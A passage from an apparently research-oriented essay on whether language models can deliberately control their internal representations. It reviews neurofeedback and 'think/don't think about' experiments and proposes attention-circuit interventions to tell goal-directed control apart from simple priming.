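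The individual results suggest that part of the effect has a simpler cause. Four of the 12 probe tests at the first layer were significant. That layer receives only the raw tokens, and a single step of attention almost certainly can't compute how 49 earlier scores relate to 49 earlier states, but it can easily pick up traces of the digits in those scores. In at least 11 of the 60 probe tests, the activations moved clearly in the wrong direction, with one-sided p-values above 0.995. On the morality sentences, Qwen3 32B's activations moved in the right direction at one depth and in the wrong direction at the other four.

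The model might respond to high scores as it would to praise. Suppose the probe gives a neutral sentence a p of 0.6, so the direct score is 60 and the reversed score is 40. If a conversation full of 60s makes the model represent everything in it slightly more favourably than a conversation full of 40s does, the probe's output will be higher under the direct score, and the test will count this as control. For a sentence that starts at 0.4, the reversed score is the higher one, so the same tendency would move the output in the opposite direction to the one rewarded. This is a guess, but it could produce both the successes and the reversals, and it would explain why most of the successes involve sentiment.

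The random scores don't rule out that the numbers themselves shift the activations, because these scores average 50 whatever the sentence. A better control would replay the scores from a session with a different sentence, so that the model received a realistic series of high or low numbers unrelated to its current state. If the activations shifted just as much, the numbers would be the cause.

The effects were also small. Cohen's d for the probe's output stayed below 0.5 in every setting. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.5 means that a random session with the direct score has a higher probe output than a random session with the reversed score 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect on the model's own classifications, measured by Cohen's h, a comparable scale, also stayed below 0.5. "Small" slightly understates an h near that limit, since an h of 0.49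 is the difference between calling 50 percent of sentences positive and calling about 74 percent positive. But the classifications are also the measure that praise would be most likely to influence.

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall control score of the 25 models that Kowalski and colleagues tested with named concepts, but it can barely shift its internal state toward a target that it has to discover.

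The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time telling the models in the prompt that a trained probe computed the score from their internal activations. The number of significant results fell slightly, from 45 to 38, and d never exceeded 0.25. So the models didn't fail only because they were looking for the answer in their text. They may have needed to know which property the probe measured, which the researchers still hadn't told them.

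### Having a state and finding it

The experiment is evidence against these four models having metacognitive control, the highest step on the scale that starts with indiscriminate copying, at least when they aren't told the target. A model with a usable sense of its own sentiment representation should have been able to connect that representation with the scores over 50 turns. The models were fairly small and released in 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also covers only what the models can learn within a conversation.

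Failure to discover what is rewarded counts much less against goal-directed control of a named concept. Someone who can picture a lemon on request may be unable to discover that a hidden score rewards activity in one patch of their visual cortex. They fail because they don't know what to aim at, which tells us little about whether they picture lemons deliberately. *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that success on its task would show privileged control, but failure doesn't show that the ability is missing.

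No model that Kowalski and colleagues tested could concentrate a concept at a requested layer, perhaps also partly because the models could not tell where that layer was. A model can tell from the text where a sentence ends, but the text doesn't show it which of its activations belong to layer 20.

The neurofeedback experiment also lacks a condition in which the models are told what the target is, which would make its failures easier to interpret. If the prompt had said that the score measured how positive the model's activations were, with the same sentences and probes, a large shift would have shown that the setup allows control and that the models lacked only the target's identity. A small shift would have suggested that these directions are hard to move while the text stays fixed. A small shift is quite possible, because in the replication of Lindsey's experiment, instructions to ignore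 or suppress deception didn't lower a deception probe's score in two Qwen models.

The results so far fit the Priming reading somewhat better. It predicts a shift when the examples share a visible theme and little or none when they don't, which is roughly what the two neurofeedback experiments found. The results are also compatible with the Control reading if models pursue goals only when they can identify the target from the text. That limit is reasonable, but it means the experiments don't support the Control reading, although a different result could have supported it strongly.

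A fairer test would let the model search among states it can already produce. The prompt could list ten words and ask the model to think about one of them each time it copies a sentence. The researchers would secretly choose one word, and the score would measure how strongly the model represented it. Each word would appear once, and neither the copied sentence nor the scores would identify the chosen one. If the model came to represent that word more strongly than the other nine over the session, and this happened whichever word the researchers chose, it must have connected the scores with what it had represented on earlier turns. Mentioning the words in the prompt would not favour the chosen one, and neither would a general response to praise.

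Even this might not be metacognition in a demanding sense. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient, because every calculation in a language model uses internal states. A model that classifies a film review uses its own representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. They would also require a representation that is about another internal state, and they suggest checking whether the model uses this representation for other purposes, such as hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. A high score in the ten-word game couldn't establish by itself that such a representation exists, so researchers would have to look inside the network for whatever connects the score to the concept.

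## What in the network could produce the effect, and would knowing settle the question?

When the prompt names the concept, the network's task is easier than finding a hidden target. Lindsey speculates that some attention heads might attend to nearly all earlier tokens, and that a tag on certain tokens could make those tokens attract more attention. He was deliberately looking for the simplest mechanism that could explain his results.

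### Ten tokens and a tag

An attention head derives a query and a key from each activation, using two fixed matrices: q = W_Q h and k = W_K h. Roughly, the query describes what a position is looking for, and the key describes what a position has to offer. The score between a position t and an earlier position t′ is

s(t, t′) = q(t) · k(t′) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into the weights that decide how much the head copies from each position:

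A(t, t′) = exp(s(t, t′)) / Σ exp(s(t, j)), summed over all positions j up to t

An attention head that gives every token about the same score spreads its attention evenly, which would explain why a trace of "aquariums" often remains when the model is told "don't think". Such a head can't explain the difference between "think" and "don't think", because it spreads its attention the same way in both prompts.

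To explain the gap, Lindsey conjectures that a circuit computes how "attention-worthy" a token or sentence is and stores the result along a direction that affects the keys. If the network adds an amount m of such a direction u to the activation at t′, the score from position t changes by m q(t) · (W_K u) / √d. The table shows how much this could matter for a head that attends to ten tokens, nine of which have a score of 0.

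| Score of the tagged token | Its share of the attention |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 86% |

For the third row, the calculation is e² / (e² + 9) = 7.39 / 16.39, or about 0.45. A modest change in the score therefore more than quadruples what the head copies from that token. The network would need to write the tag only once, while reading the prompt, and every later position with a suitable query would respond to it. A tag that repels attention would still leave a small trace, as in the first row. A more strongly repelling tag could make the trace too small to measure, which would fit the results from open-weight models in which "do not think about" returns the concept to about the level seen when it is never mentioned.

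It's less clear where the tag would go. In "Don't think about aquariums", "don't" comes before the noun, so the network could tag the noun itself. But in the promises and threats, the outcome comes after the noun, so the tag would have to sit on a later token, such as "rewarded" or the full stop, that had already picked up the concept from the noun. Alternatively, the reply's queries could change, since a score depends on both the query and the key.

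Lindsey gives a different illustration, in which "think about" might tag the tokens of the upcoming sentence. Taken literally, this would draw attention to words like "painting". That attention could pass the concept along once it had reached those words, but couldn't bring it there from the prompt.

### Machinery for talking about a topic

Lindsey explains why training would produce such a tag by proposing that "think about" reuses machinery that developed for talking about a requested topic. This is plausible because users often ask chatbots to write about something and rarely ask them to think about it silently. Training also mostly rewards what a model writes, so a circuit that selects a topic for the text would be useful far more often than one that selects a topic for private thought.

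If he is right, the attention heads that matter for "write a sentence about aquariums" should also matter for "think about aquariums", and disabling them should weaken both effects. Lindsey didn't test this. It would be hard to test with the existing measurements, because his concept vectors may partly reflect preparation to speak. The vectors that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made from pictures would suit this comparison better.

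A circuit learned for another purpose could still be used for deliberate control. People who silently rehearse a phone number use many of the brain systems involved in speech, and we still say they are doing so on purpose. But the conjecture explains how a model could respond to "think about" without having learned anything about managing its thoughts.

### What researchers have traced so far

Nobody seems to have traced the circuit behind the think/don't-think gap, but there is circuit-level work on several related questions, and some of it bears on the tag.

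*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a network can mark a word at the word's own position. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the "not". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at the end of the phrase ("an amphibian") whether "not" had come before it. Early attention had evidently added information about the negation at that position.

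The next step differs from what Lindsey describes. Around layer 14 in Llama, attention carried a new concept to the end of the prompt, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". For over 80 percent of prompts, the ten words that the attention output most promoted in at least one layer included words related to the negated phrase. For just over 30 percent, there was evidence that attention suppressed the original concept. So the mark seems to change what later positions receive, and perhaps not how much they attend.

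This suggests a rival explanation for the think/don't-think gap. What a head copies from a word depends on the weight it gives the word and on the activation there. A tag changes the weight, but "don't" could also change the activation at "aquariums", so that later positions copy a weaker version of the concept with the same weight. Zhou and colleagues studied factual completions, and "not aquariums" has no obvious opposite, so their result shows only that such a change in activation is possible.

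Measurements of attention don't clearly favour the tag. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that average attention to a concept's tokens was only slightly lower under "do not mention" (1.0 percent) than under an instruction to include the concept (1.2 percent). Some heads in the middle layers showed the opposite pattern, most clearly a head in layer 14 that gave the concept 6.8 percentage points more attention when the prompt prohibited it. That head might help the model check what to avoid, or the difference might only reflect the word order of the two prompts. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and call for causal tests.

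Averages over heads can also hide a tag. If one head out of 1,000 raised its attention to a word from 10 to 45 percent, the average would rise by only 0.035 percentage points. The same problem affects *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which added "Do not use the word" and the natural answer to 2,500 fill-in questions for Qwen2.5 7B. When that answer was very likely without the instruction, attention to the forbidden word averaged 1.1 percent when the model used the word and 1.2 percent when it avoided it.

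Rana found the difference between success and failure in the last six of the 28 layers. At the final layer, the MLP raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Replacing the late activations in successful cases with those from a prompt without the prohibition made the word more likely again. This is evidence against explaining every effect of a prohibition by how much attention the word gets. But Rana compared outcomes under a single instruction and measured what the model was about to write, while the copying task compares two instructions and measures what the model represents.

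Disabling attention heads gives stronger evidence than measuring their attention. Mann and colleagues disabled heads one at a time after "do not mention X" and measured how likely the model was to write X. Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound, the increase in the word's likelihood caused by the prohibition. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were around layers 12 to 17. If "don't think about" works similarly, the trace it leaves could be the net result of heads with opposing effects, which a single tag would not fully explain.

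One could test the tag explanation directly by separating the attention weights from the content that the heads copy. An experimenter would run two prompts that differ in one word, "Do think about aquariums" and "Don't think about aquariums", and force the second run to use the first run's attention weights. If the gap between the runs closed, the weights were responsible, as the tag explanation predicts. If it stayed open, the difference was in the copied content. Zhou and colleagues already hold attention weights fixed in some of their experiments.

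### The argument from small models

The researchers who replicated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models favour a simple tagging mechanism for a different reason. The effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as their largest, and shows no clear trend with size. They think metacognition is unlikely in such a small model. They say confirming the tagging explanation would require analysing the attention circuits.

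This is a fairly good argument against metacognitive control in the small models, because it's hard to see why training would have taught a tiny model to monitor and correct its own representations. But size is only indirect evidence. A thermostat regulates its own temperature reading with very little machinery, so a feedback loop needn't require billions of parameters.

The argument doesn't apply to goal-directed control, which needs no information about one's own internal states. Rats have much smaller brains than people, yet they passed both of Balleine and Dickinson's tests for goal-directed action. The replication's size comparison doesn't address whether a model with 270 million parameters can act on a goal.

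A similar effect in small and large models does not imply a similar cause. Suppose the gap in cosine similarity is 0.06 in both. A tag might produce the whole gap in the small model but only 0.03 of it in the large model, where some other process produces the rest. The gap would then show no trend with model size even though the mechanism had changed. Whether a trend appears also depends on the measure, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that larger Claude models tended to hold the target in the J-lens readout more often.

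Some evidence suggests that models differ in related abilities. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* reports an experiment in which ten open-weight models, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, repeated a fixed sentence and received scores based on their own activations. Three shifted their scores in the instructed direction, by 0.4 to 1.8 points on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100. The other seven models' shifts were within 0.2 points of zero. The three had 27 to 31 billion parameters, but other models of about that size showed no effect. The paper does not identify the source of the effect and suggests causal interventions to find it.

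These shifts are tiny, and they may have nothing to do with thinking about a named word. But they suggest that some models can do something with feedback that others can't, while nearly every model can strengthen a named concept. A tag could fully explain the effect in the smallest models but only partly explain it in some larger ones. The tag is still the preferable explanation because it is simpler, until someone finds an effect in the larger models that it can't produce. The running character count may be such an effect, because tagging a word in the prompt wouldn't keep the count up to date.

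A more direct test of metacognition would start from heads that respond to a model's internal state. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, looked for such heads by inserting a concept vector at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asking the model where the change was. In three model families, they found "gate" heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads in a later layer that help select the position.

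Experimenters could disable the gate heads during the copying task. If the think/don't-think gap survived, it wouldn't depend on those heads detecting internal changes, although the model might have another way to detect them. If the gap shrank, experimenters would need to check that disabling the heads hadn't damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Does a mechanism rule out control?

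Confirming the tag would not show that the model lacks control over its representation of aquariums. Attention heads would be copying a tagged word, but even a model that pursues the goal in the fullest sense has to use attention to carry the concept from the prompt to the copied sentence. The use of attention therefore can't favour the Priming reading.

Human control has mechanisms too. When a person concentrates on one voice in a noisy room, the brain strengthens some signals relative to others, and nobody takes this as proof that people can't concentrate. Likewise, both sides of the dispute about the brain-injured patient agreed that the brain activity occurred and disagreed only about its cause.

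A mechanism can still count against control if it responds to the wrong things. We know that a person doesn't guide the widening of their pupils partly because we know that the reflex responds to light and that the person's aims normally make no difference. For a language model, the question is what sets the tag. If the tag depends only on a few words near "aquariums", the Priming reading is right. If many different prompts lead to the same internal state whenever thinking about aquariums is the better option, and that state sets the tag, the mechanism implements control rather than being an alternative to it.

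The tag alone doesn't show whether the effect is deliberate control or priming, since a word could be tagged "worth attending to" because it appears in a familiar phrase or because it matters to a goal. To find out which, experimenters would have to vary the word's availability and the instruction's effect separately.

### Blocking the word

One intervention is to stop the copied sentence from attending to "aquariums". The method that Zhou and colleagues use to disable attention is too broad for this, because it lets a position attend only to itself and the first token in the text, so the model couldn't read the sentence it has to copy. A narrower version would block only the concept's tokens and send their share of the attention to the first token, where heads often direct attention when no other token is relevant. In the six models that Zhou and colleagues measured, the last token of the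 prompt gave 64 to 80 percent of its attention to itself and the first token. Deleting the tagged word instead would raise the share of each of the other nine tokens in the ten-token example from 6 to 11 percent, which would strengthen whatever they contain.

If the concept disappeared, the model must have been retrieving it from the word as it copied the sentence. If it survived, the model had probably stored it at later tokens in the prompt, as the results with promises and threats suggest. Neither outcome would distinguish deliberate control from priming. Blocking those later tokens as well wouldn't either, because it would remove the concept under any explanation.

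It would be more informative to disable only half of the attention heads that normally carry the concept and see whether the others carry more. Networks sometimes compensate for disabled heads during ordinary prediction, so experimenters would also have to run the test with a prompt that only mentions aquariums. If the other heads compensated only when the prompt gave the model a reason to think about aquariums, that would resemble someone finding another way to reach a goal after the first was blocked.

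### Moving the instruction to another prompt

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for a second intervention. The researchers gave OLMo-2 models instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly" and recorded the activations at the final punctuation mark. They then inserted them at a filler token in a prompt that contained the question but no instruction. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking, so the activations at a single position had stored much of the instruction before the model processed the question.

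In the copying task, researchers could move the activations from "Think about trumpets" into a prompt that merely mentions aquariums. Taking them from "Think about aquariums" would be a poor test, because they might bring the concept of aquariums with them. If the network's representation of trumpets then grew stronger, the transplant would have carried the content of the instruction. If its representation of aquariums grew stronger instead, the transplant would have carried something like a general command to think about the available topic, since the original instruction never mentioned aquariums. The word's presence couldn't explain that increase, because the prompt mentions aquariums with or without the transplant.

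A failure would be harder to interpret. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that inserting activations at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the separate effects, so a test that inserted them at only one layer at a time could miss a command that was present. They also found that models without instruction training form similar summaries but can't use them to select the right processing for the task. If "think about" relies on the same ability, a base model should show a much weaker effect.

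### One mechanism or many

The case for a goal would be stronger if the same components produced the effect for instructions, rewards, descriptions such as "citrus fruits", and silent counting. Experimenters could find the heads that matter most for one of these and disable them during the others. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a model that handles images and text and is instructed to rely on one or the other. The two sets of 40 heads that contributed most to following each instruction had only five heads in common, but all five ranked in the top ten.

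In a network with 1,000 heads, two random sets of 40 would share 1.6 heads on average, so an overlap of five is more than expected by chance, but not large. A similar result for "think about" would suggest that the tasks share a few heads and otherwise use separate ones. The shared heads might represent the goal, but they might also just help the model follow instructions of any kind or copy from the prompt.

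Experimenters could help distinguish these possibilities by combining the transplant with prompts whose wording and meaning conflict. For example, they could take the activations from the end of "If you don't think about aquariums, you will be punished" and insert them into a prompt that merely mentions trumpets. If this strengthened the network's representation of trumpets, and the activations from "If you think about aquariums, you will be punished" did not, the network must have stored a conclusion about what to do that it could apply to a different word.
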